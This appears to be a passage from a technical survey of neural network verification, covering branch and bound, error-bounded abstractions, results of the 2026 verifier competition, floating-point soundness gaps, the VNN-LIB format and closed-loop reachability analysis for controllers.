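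Linear bounds are less precise than star sets, but computing them takes little more than matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. Memory then becomes the limit because, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard programs must hold all the weights and coefficients of the bounds on a single processor. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to divide this data among several processors.

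### Branch and bound

At *x* = 0, every enclosure in the table allows *y* = 1, although the true value is 0. This does not affect a proof that *y* ≤ 1, but it means that none of the enclosures can prove that *y* ≤ |*x*| + 0.2. That property is true, since *y* = |*x*|, but the point *x* = 0, *y* = 1 violates it.

Splitting the input range at zero removes the error. Both neurons are stable in each half, so the program computes the output exactly. The property holds in both halves, so it holds over the whole range.

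Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Compute bounds for the current case. If they prove the property, close the case.
2. Otherwise, search for an input that really violates the property. If there is one, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, split the case into smaller ones and repeat.

Gokavarapu states that splitting a case into smaller ones is sound when the smaller cases together contain every behaviour of the original. Any counterexample would then also appear in at least one of them.

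A program can split an input range, as above, or split on an undecided neuron by fixing it as active in one case and inactive in the other. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. With thousands of inputs, halving the range of one barely changes the bounds, so neuron splitting usually works better. Because a ReLU network has finitely many neurons, neuron splitting always reaches an answer eventually, provided that the program solves the remaining linear problems exactly. The number of cases can still grow exponentially. This approach is faster than the mixed-integer solvers of the previous section because a graphics processor can compute bounds for many cases at once.

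### Straight pieces with an error term

Smooth activations such as tanh have no exact encoding in straight pieces. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, replace each smooth curve *ψ* with a function $\hat\psi$ made of straight pieces and add an explicit error term:

$$\psi(z) = \hat\psi(z) + \varepsilon, \qquad |\varepsilon| \le e$$

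Here *e* is the largest gap between the curve and the pieces. The verifier lets ε take any value within that limit, so the model contains the original curve.

For example, the small network's output |*x*| is a two-piece model of the curve *x*². They agree at −1, 0 and 1, and between those points they differ most at ±0.5, where |*x*| is 0.5 and *x*² is 0.25. Therefore *x*² = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) + ε, with |ε| at most 0.25. Four equal pieces reduce the maximum error to 0.0625 but require more ReLUs. Schwartz and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of ReLUs can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces. The result is a ReLU network with one extra bounded unknown per unit, which exact solvers can accept directly.

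Errors from early layers can grow on the way to the output. If a unit's output has an error of 0.1 and passes through a weight of 3 into a curve whose steepest slope is 2, the error can shift that curve's output by up to 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. Adding up such contributions gives a limit on the whole network's error. This limit is usually higher than the true maximum error, because the calculation uses the steepest slope everywhere and doesn't account for errors that cancel out.

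It is still useful for deciding how to divide the pieces among the units. Adding pieces reduces the error but makes the problem harder to solve, so Schwartz and colleagues fix the total number of pieces and give more of them to the units whose errors matter most. They tested this on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which training shapes a separate curve for every unit. With an average of five pieces per unit, their allocation gave a narrower output range than an equal allocation on 10 of 13 networks, a wider range on two and the same range on one.

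The networks were small, with between 20 and about 22,000 parameters. On a network with 53,200 parameters, the solver exceeded its limit of 1,000 seconds for all but the smallest numbers of pieces. On the largest network the solver could handle, a weather model, the width of the output range fell from 0.715 to 0.511 when each input could vary by 0.01 in either direction. When the inputs could vary ten times as much, the width rose only to 0.691, which suggests that much of the width comes from the error terms rather than from the inputs. The ranges are also not strict guarantees, because the program compared each curve with its pieces at 1,000 points and left out the correction for error between those points. The researchers found this correction negligible in the cases they checked by hand.

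### How the tools performed in 2026

The annual competition of network verifiers shows how well these methods work in practice. In July 2026 the organisers compared 13 tools. The regular track contained 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in all, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Every team chose from a few cloud machines of equal cost, some with a graphics processor and some with more ordinary processor cores. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 questions counted as much as one with 1,080. Ladner and colleagues report these results, among others:

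| Tool | Questions answered | Proofs | Counterexamples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 489.3 |

α,β-CROWN, the winner, answered 94% of the questions. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses mixed-integer solving for some smaller networks. PyRAT, in third place, relies on zonotopes, and nnenum on star sets. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant that never splits into cases, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting therefore seems to matter mainly for proofs, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

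Vibecheck, which came second, was built in two months by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the methods described so far: zonotopes, star sets, linear bounds with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer solving, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older tool, which answered fewer than half as many questions, though it ran without a graphics processor and was entered in only about half the benchmarks. Vibecheck is not on the organisers' list of tools that gave incorrect answers. Its methods were mostly known already, so its result is evidence that a coding agent directed by two experts can turn published techniques into a competitive verifier.

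A score of 94% does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use. The participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Teams also see the benchmarks in advance and may tune their tools to them. The organisers want to reduce this tuning. But proposers often made their benchmarks harder on purpose. For two sets of image classifiers, for example, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that basic CROWN could verify.

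### Network size and input range

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its 18 questions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Some image-generating networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each confined to a small range. When fewer inputs vary, and by smaller amounts, more neurons are stable and the bounds are tighter.

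Many of the ranges are very small. In one benchmark, about a camera moving indoors, the questions cover movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Almost a third of all questions in the regular track came from another benchmark, whose sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

In the questions about the competition's two small vision transformers, each colour value of a pixel can change by only one of its 255 brightness steps. These networks correctly classify only about 60% of unaltered images.

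Training a network with verification in mind can keep its bounds tight, which makes it easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, using almost 35 days of running time in total. The timeout rate was highest, at 14%, for a wide network that had to tolerate changes of two brightness steps. This network classified 85% of the original images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 60% kept their correct label under every permitted change. For a network of the same design that had to tolerate eight steps, only 1% of the runs timed out, but accuracy was 58%, and α,β-CROWN could prove that only 35% of the images kept their correct label.

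### Guarantees from samples

Some tools handle larger networks by giving a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include a method called conformal prediction. In the simplest form of this method, the program runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the largest output. If it then draws one more input in the same way, the chance that the new output is larger than all 999 is at most 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to produce the largest output. This holds for a network of any size because the method uses only the network's outputs.

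The guarantee concerns typical inputs, whereas an enclosure covers every input. A network that fails on one input in a million will almost certainly pass the conformal check, but an attacker could still find such an input. The guarantee also holds only if later inputs come from the same random process as the samples. NNV's developers state that the method provides only probabilistic guarantees.

SobolBox, another competitor, samples the network and searches for its extreme outputs instead of using such a formula. It declares the property true if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition's table lists 204 "proofs" for SobolBox, so a positive result in the table does not always mean that a tool covered every input.

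### Language models

The attention layers of a language model multiply many pairs of computed numbers. Linear bounds must enclose each product between flat surfaces, and the errors add up. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two kinds of adjustable linear bounds to enclose these products more tightly.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer kind of zonotope, in which coefficients may multiply one another and must satisfy additional equations. It can represent the products exactly and can also record that the proportions from a softmax add up to 1. In the paper's example, three words have shares of attention between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The three lower limits add up to 1, so every share must equal its lower limit, and the first word leads the second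 by 0.2. Taken separately, the ranges would allow these two words to tie at 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to analyse GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model first converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers, and the researchers let each number vary slightly. For one attention unit in the first layer, they proved rigorously that the most-attended word stayed the same in all 60 test sentences when each number shifted by up to 0.0005. For another first-layer unit, which earlier research had assigned the same role, they could prove this for only one sentence.

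The results for deeper layers are weaker. To keep the list of generators from growing, the researchers replaced the layers up to a given point with one linear model plus an error term. They estimated the error from samples and, for GPT-2, doubled the estimate for safety. If some input causes a larger error than they allowed for, the enclosure is wrong. A formula gives a guaranteed limit on the error, but this limit is much larger. On a small test transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the guaranteed limit. The researchers tried 450 combinations of inputs and shift sizes on GPT-2 and a smaller model, and found no counterexample to any certified result.

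The permitted changes, shifts of 0.001 to 0.002, were also only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest alternative word, so the input range contained no sentence other than the original. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per case. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the property may hold in many more cases than the method certified.

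Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with larger changes (replacing words with synonyms) and larger models (GPT-2 and four models with between one and two billion parameters). They verified one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For each layer, they computed the internal values that altered sentences produce and enclosed those, rather than carrying an enclosure from the input through all the layers. The proof for a layer covers everything in that layer's enclosure, but other inputs from the same range could produce values outside it.

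They asked whether the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a model's layers behave like those layers. In GPT-2, the proven bound on the difference grew in later layers. The differences that attacks found also grew, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one simplified network with verification in mind reduced its bound by about 90%.

Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen are developing enclosures for whole language models. They describe *ZonoGPT* (2026) as a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models.

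## From the mathematical network to the program that runs

The encodings and enclosures described so far treat a network's weights and values as exact real numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation, so the program that runs computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this the implementation gap.

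### How rounding can flip a comparison

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of digits, so the spacing between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart just above 1, but 2 apart just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴).

Suppose a network takes an input *x* between 0.6 and 1, computes two scores and chooses the higher one:

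$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216, \qquad B = 0.5$$

In real arithmetic, the ReLU is always active and the two constants cancel, so *A* = *x* and *A* wins for every permitted input. In 32-bit arithmetic, *x* + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216, because the next representable number is 16,777,218. The subtraction then gives 0, and *B* wins for every permitted input. *A* wins again with 64-bit numbers, or in 32 bits if the software combines the two constants before adding *x*.

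Trained networks rarely contain constants this large. Their rounding errors are usually tiny and change a decision only when two scores are almost equal. But rounding can also break a property of a single operation. For example, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, a smooth activation that never decreases in real arithmetic, sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic.

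The same network can also give different results on different machines, because a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Parallel processors may change that order from run to run. Cordeiro and colleagues add that software libraries choose among several algorithms for the same layer, and that some merge neighbouring layers to save time.

### Verified networks that fail when run

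Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such failures in trained networks. They tested two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs, with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer solving. For each network, they took 32 images that had passed MIPVerify's robustness check and dimmed each one until it only just passed. They then used the verifier to find an altered image that almost changed the label, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

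Jia and Rinard tried this on five standard implementations of the same layers and found violations in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. These results show that a property can fail in the running program even when a verifier reports that it holds. They don't estimate how often ordinary proofs fail, because Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for near misses.

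Violations were harder to find for CROWN, the linear-bounds method, because its looser bounds leave a margin. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically to exploit CROWN, which merges an always-active neuron with the next layer. Merging changes nothing in real arithmetic, but it makes the rounding differ from the running program's. They found violations of CROWN's result in all five implementations.

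Jia and Rinard argue against handling rounding errors by verifying a slightly larger input range than necessary. They point out that nothing guarantees the margin is large enough, and that an attacker who supplies the network can magnify its rounding errors.

In 2021 Zombori and colleagues attacked the verifier's own arithmetic instead, by exploiting rounding inside a mixed-integer solver. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have this weakness, and that Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed program use different precision. Their own attack has neither limitation. They built networks that detect when they are run with a particular precision or order of operations, and misbehave only then. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks correctly.

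Their argument also explains why careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough. In 64-bit arithmetic, the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ depends on the order of addition. A verifier that cancels the two large numbers first gets exactly 1 without rounding, so its guaranteed range is the single number 1. A program that adds 1 to 2⁵³ first loses the 1 to rounding and returns 0. The verifier's range therefore contains the real-number sum but not the program's output.

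To plant such a backdoor, an attacker must supply the network and know the target machine. A developer who verifies their own network mainly has to worry about cases where the network only narrowly satisfies the property.

### Bringing the proof and the program together

A verifier can allow for rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, and by adding the largest error that the running program could make. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact arithmetic, but it depends on how the program computes each layer, so they want verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point numbers on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues argue that such a guarantee requires knowing the orders in which the deployed program may add numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point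 Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for proofs that rely on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

Another remedy is to quantise the network, which restricts it to a small set of evenly spaced values, often 8-bit integers. Sums of integers are the same in any order, as long as the totals fit in the available bits. Jia and Rinard describe a version that still runs on floating-point hardware. If all weights and all values between layers are multiples of 1/8, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/64. As long as the rounding error stays below 1/128, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/64 recovers the exact answer.

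Quantised networks need different verification methods, such as SMT solvers that reason about individual bits, or integer programming. Even extremely quantised networks can still be hard to verify. The 2026 competition of network verifiers included traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all +1 or −1. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, but no tool proved any of the properties.

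A third approach is to apply general software verifiers, such as CBMC and ESBMC, to the code itself, including its rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools perform poorly on neural network code because of its size and complexity. Automated testing currently works better, but it cannot prove that no violation exists.

### The files that state the question

Verifiers usually take two files as input. One lists the network's operations and weights in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format. The other contains the property to be checked, in a format called VNN-LIB. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation for convolution, a standard image-processing layer, states only that the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". ONNX also doesn't fix the order of additions.

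A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the user must negate the property. For the small network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) and the property that *y* is at most 1.5, the main part of a file in the new version 2.0 reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of version 1.0, which had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input list and one output list, which ruled out many useful properties. For example, to prove that a network's output never falls when an input rises, a verifier has to compare two runs of the same network.

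| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in one question | One | Several, including copies of the same one |
| Inputs and outputs | One list of each | Several lists of each |
| Values inside the network | Not available | Available by name |
| Type of number | Not stated | Stated, such as 32-bit floating point |
| Grammar and meaning | Informal | Formal, and checked in the proof assistant Agda |

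The new version also lets a user declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. A verifier can then reuse bounds from one network when analysing the other, for instance when it compares a network with its quantised copy.

Because ONNX has no formally defined meaning, Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB in terms of a "network theory", a list of what any network format must supply, including its number types and the function each model computes. A formal account of ONNX could supply these later. A working group began writing one for safety-related systems in 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026.

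The type `real` in the file above explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues accept that the result may then be unsound for the running program, but they think it would be equally undesirable to exclude the many existing tools that ignore rounding.

Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in versions 1.0 and 2.0, and tools fell back on 1.0 when they could not parse something in 2.0. Ladner and colleagues plan to move fully to 2.0 next year.

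### Building the property into the network

When VNN-LIB cannot express a property, a benchmark designer can add layers that compute it. The ml4acopf benchmark uses networks that predict how to run a power grid at the lowest cost, given the demand at each point of the grid. The predicted solution must obey physical and engineering limits: power must balance at every junction, no line may carry too much power, and generators and voltages must stay within their ranges. Checking these limits requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the designers attached a second component that calculates how far the prediction violates each limit. The property then states only that the violation never exceeds a tolerance.

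Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, tests whether the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear formula in its inputs. Version 1.0 could not relate outputs to inputs in this way, so the designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network and a final layer that combines them with the output. The same method works for the small network. To prove that *y* is never less than *x*, one can add an output equal to *y* − *x* and prove that it is never negative.

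Version 2.0 makes this method unnecessary for LinearizeNN because an assertion can add and multiply inputs and outputs. It still has no sine or cosine, so ml4acopf still needs its extra component. Designers also use the method to build physical dynamics into a network. The drawback, as Roy and colleagues note, is that the verified file is no longer the file that runs. A mistake in the added layers would mean that even a correct proof establishes the wrong property.

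### From physical units to network inputs

Engineers state properties in metres and seconds, but networks usually receive rescaled numbers. If the training code converted a speed *v* in m/s to (*v* − 20)/10, the condition "at least 30 m/s" becomes "at least 1". If somebody writes 30 in the query by mistake, the proof covers only speeds of 320 m/s or more, and the verifier cannot detect the error.

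Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. It also affects discrete inputs. If a network receives 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", an exact query would allow only those two values, but each such input adds cases to the search. Users therefore often allow the whole range from 0 to 1, and the verifier may then return a counterexample at a meaningless value such as 0.97.

In the specification language Vehicle, the user states the property in the original units and writes down the conversion. Vehicle's compiler generates the queries over network inputs. It can also pass the result to Agda, where a user can prove a property of a larger program that contains the network. For a car, the verifier would prove a property of the network's rescaled inputs and outputs. A proof in Agda would then show that any network with this property behaves correctly in physical units, and that the car's software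 is safe with any such network.

CAISAR, a platform with its own specification language, supports more verifiers and lets several work together. Both languages can load a dataset directly, which saves a lot of writing. In VNN-LIB 1.0, a robustness property for one input with 792 values took about two thousand lines. Of the tools Cordeiro and colleagues compared, only Vehicle addressed the embedding gap, and it did not address the implementation gap.

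### Checking a counterexample

Rounding also complicates the simple test for counterexamples, which is to run the network and look at the output. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on all the limits in a property, which can change the answer. For the small network with *x* between −1 and 1, the property "*y* is at most 1" is true. If the organisers accepted inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range, *x* = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. Under those rules, one tool could correctly prove the property while another correctly refuted it.

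In 2026 Ladner and colleagues allowed no tolerance on inputs. They ran every submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX networks, on an ordinary processor. The outcome depended on the output:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had declared the property true lost points.
- If the output missed a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ (0.0001), the tool still received full points, but its answer did not count against tools that had declared the property true.

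The tolerance exists because the verifier and ONNX Runtime may compute slightly different values for a genuine counterexample close to the limit. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a counterexample that is valid only within the tolerance can no longer cause another tool to be penalised. The organisers acknowledge that their reference program also rounds. Fixing its version makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but another program might give different verdicts.

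### Wrong answers in 2026

The competition recorded incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools, counting both false proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample as incorrect.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54), three others (4) |
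| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Image distortions (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers correctly, but scored zero on that benchmark because of penalties.

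The organisers can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported that all 200 properties of the two vision transformers were true, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed images for which a standard search found a counterexample, and no tool found one among the rest. ACT may be right, and its developers compare its bounds with sample runs of the network, but the competition provides no evidence for or against the properties that only ACT reported as true.

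Benchmarks with known answers address this problem. On SAT ReLU, the benchmark of 100 logic puzzles, four tools answered every question correctly. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods, so a tool that fails to find one might wrongly declare the property true. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples, PyRAT found 7 and SuperSimple found none. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark, and their tool's only incorrect result was on it. In 2026 the organisers still relied on submitted counterexamples to settle disagreements, but they are considering scoring such benchmarks against the known answers.

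### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also supply evidence for a "holds": the weights with which the constraints of each case add up to a contradiction, as in the proof for the two-neuron network. It writes the constraints as $A\mathbf{v} \le \mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ lists all the variables, and supplies a list of weights $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ with

$$\boldsymbol{\lambda} \ge 0, \qquad \boldsymbol{\lambda}^{\top} A = 0, \qquad \boldsymbol{\lambda}^{\top} \mathbf{b} < 0$$

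These weights are a Farkas certificate. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results gives the false statement that 0 is at most a negative number. A checker only has to confirm that no weight is negative, that the variables cancel and that the right-hand side of the sum is below zero. Gokavarapu requires the weights to be exact fractions so that rounding cannot affect the check. If the verifier has split the question into cases, the proof consists of the certificates for all the cases.

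Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, produces proofs for networks with ReLUs and some similar operations. Its built-in proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can still cause a mistake. Another checker uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. It is written in Imandra, a language in which programs can be proved correct.

Such a certificate guards against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it does not cover rounding in the deployed program because it applies to the network over real numbers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require a proof whenever a tool declares a property true.

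## Modelling physical dynamics and closing the loop

A controller and its surroundings form a closed loop, in which each decision changes the controller's later inputs. The proofs described so far cover a single run of a network, so they cannot show that a car keeps its distance over several seconds. To prove this, the verifier also needs a model of how the car and its surroundings move between decisions.

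### Equations, modes and disturbances

Modellers usually describe motion with differential equations, which state how fast each quantity changes. A standard example is the adaptive cruise control benchmark from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" for programs that verify physical systems under computer control. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, use the same equations for both cars:

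$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

Here *x* is the car's position, *v* its speed, *a* its acceleration and *c* the acceleration the controller commands. A dot means "rate of change of". The last term is air drag. The terms −2*a* + 2*c* make *a* approach *c* gradually, covering about 63% of the difference in half a second.

| | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
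| Starting position | 90 to 110 m | 10 to 11 m |
| Starting speed | 32 to 32.2 m/s | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Starting acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Command *c* | −2 m/s² throughout | New value from the network every 0.1 s |

The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the driver's chosen speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the car's own speed *v*, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. The property is that the distance stays at or above 10 + 1.4·*v* metres for 5 seconds.

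These equations suit only a moving car. The lead car would stop after about 16 seconds, and the equations would then make it drive backwards. A hybrid automaton avoids this by dividing the behaviour into modes. Each mode has its own equations and a condition that must hold while the system stays in it. Jumps connect the modes, and each jump has a condition that permits it and may reset some variables. A braking car, for example, would jump from "braking" to "stopped" when its speed reaches zero. A digital controller can be modelled the same way, with a clock variable that counts up to 0.1 s and a jump that then recalculates the command and resets the clock.

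Modellers represent wind, friction and other unknown influences as a disturbance, a variable for which they know only the limits. The verifier must consider every value within those limits. ARCH-COMP's unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, adds an error between -0.0001 and 0.0001 to the acceleration. JuliaReach, one of the competing tools, interprets this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

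### One control period

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) notes that no algorithm can decide exactly which states are reachable in sufficiently general hybrid systems. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, one control period at a time. The first period for the two cars runs as follows.

1. Enclose the state. From the starting ranges, the distance is between 79 and 100 m, and the lead car is between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s faster.
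2. Bound the network's output for all these inputs, for instance with linear bounds. Suppose this gives a command between −1 and 1 m/s².
3. Advance the equations by 0.1 s with the command held constant. The follower's speed is then between about 29.99 and 30.21 m/s, and the distance is between about 79.2 and 100.2 m.
4. Use these ranges as the new starting state and repeat. Five seconds take 50 periods.

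The required distance after the first period is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.21 = 52.3 m, so the property holds with a wide margin. The tool must also check the moments between two decisions, so it computes a flowpipe, a set that contains every state the cars pass through during the period.

The usual way to model a command that is held constant (a zero-order hold) is to treat it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero, as *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes.

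### How errors accumulate

Suppose a vehicle is *x* metres from the centre of its lane. Every half second, the controller measures *x* and sets the sideways speed to *u* = −*x*. After one period, the new offset is *x* + 0.5*u* = 0.5*x*, so the offset halves every time. If the vehicle starts within 1 m of the centre, it is within 1 mm after ten periods.

Now suppose the verifier stores one range for *x* and another for *u*. Both run from −1 to 1, so *x* + 0.5*u* runs from −1.5 to 1.5. Separate ranges lose the fact that *u* always points towards the centre, so the verifier's enclosure grows by half in every period and extends 58 m to either side after ten periods.

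Faster control makes this worse. With a period of 0.1 s, the same 5 seconds take 50 periods. The enclosure grows by only a tenth in each period, but it ends up extending 117 m to either side. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, describe the same conflict for a taxiing aircraft. Frequent updates usually improve control, but they reduce the area in which existing methods can prove safety, because every step adds approximation error.

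The remedy is to keep *u* as a formula in *x*. Linear bounds on the network already have this form. For the motion, many tools use Taylor models, each of which consists of a polynomial in the starting values and an interval for the remaining error. For example, for angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians,

$$\sin\theta = \theta - \frac{\theta^3}{6} + \varepsilon, \qquad |\varepsilon| \le 0.00027$$

CROWN-Reach, a tool that extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops, inserts the network's linear bounds into the Taylor models. In the lane example, the two terms in *x* then combine to 0.5*x* and the enclosure shrinks as it should. In realistic systems, the error intervals remain and still accumulate from one period to the next.

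Splitting the starting states into smaller boxes reduces these errors, as it does for a single network. In 2025 JuliaReach used 240 boxes for one benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and 58 minutes for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables that the tool splits, so halving the range of each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables would produce 4,096 boxes.

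*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead joins all the periods into one graph that contains a copy of the network and the equations of motion for each. It encloses each nonlinear equation between linear bounds, so the methods for verifying networks apply to the whole graph. Branch and bound can then split an undecided neuron in one period or the range of a speed in another, whichever helps more.

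Their model advances in discrete steps. ARCH-COMP's method for building such a model is forward Euler integration, which assumes that every rate of change stays constant during a step. After 0.1 s, this gives the lead car an acceleration of −0.41 m/s² and an unchanged speed, whereas the differential equations give an acceleration of −0.37 m/s² and a 0.02 m/s drop in speed. A proof about the discrete model therefore applies to the continuous one only if the disturbance is large enough to cover such differences.

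### A grid of cells

Following the motion period by period can prove safety only up to the last period computed. Dividing the state space into a grid of cells can remove this limit. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a network verifier to find every action the controller might take in each cell, then uses the equations of motion to find which cells the system can reach next. The result is a finite graph, and an ordinary graph search can find every cell from which the system might reach an unsafe one in any number of periods.

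The lane example needs only four cells: −4 to −2, −2 to 0, 0 to 2, and 2 to 4 m. In the last cell, *u* lies between −4 and −2, so *x* + 0.5*u* lies between 0 and 3. From the cell between 0 and 2, the vehicle moves to somewhere between −1 and 2. The other two cells mirror these, so no transition leaves the grid, and the vehicle is within 4 m of the centre at every measurement, however long it drives. The calculation uses the same crude ranges as before, but it succeeds because *u* has only one sign within each cell, so it no longer loses the direction of movement.

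However, the graph also allows a vehicle in the last cell to stay there indefinitely, since the range from 0 to 3 overlaps that cell. In reality, the offset halves every time. The grid therefore proves that the vehicle stays within 4 m but not that it approaches the centre. Smaller cells would make the model more precise, but their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with ten divisions for each of 12 variables has a trillion cells.

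Kresse and colleagues use controllers that choose a single action for each cell, so the verifier does not need to bound a network. Their program computes a tube of the states the system could pass through between decisions. The program stops when all the states the system could reach in the next step already lie within those of the current step. If the tubes computed by then contain no unsafe state, later tubes won't either.

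ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use a grid for controllers that react continuously. In each cell, they replace the network with a linear formula plus an error range, which turns the closed loop into differential equations that existing tools can handle. Because the aircraft may leave the cell during a step, the formula must be valid over a larger region. They estimate that region by simulation, check that the computed motion stays inside it, and enlarge it if the check fails. The LinearizeNN benchmark in the competition for network verifiers comes from this work.

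### ARCH-COMP in 2025 and 2026

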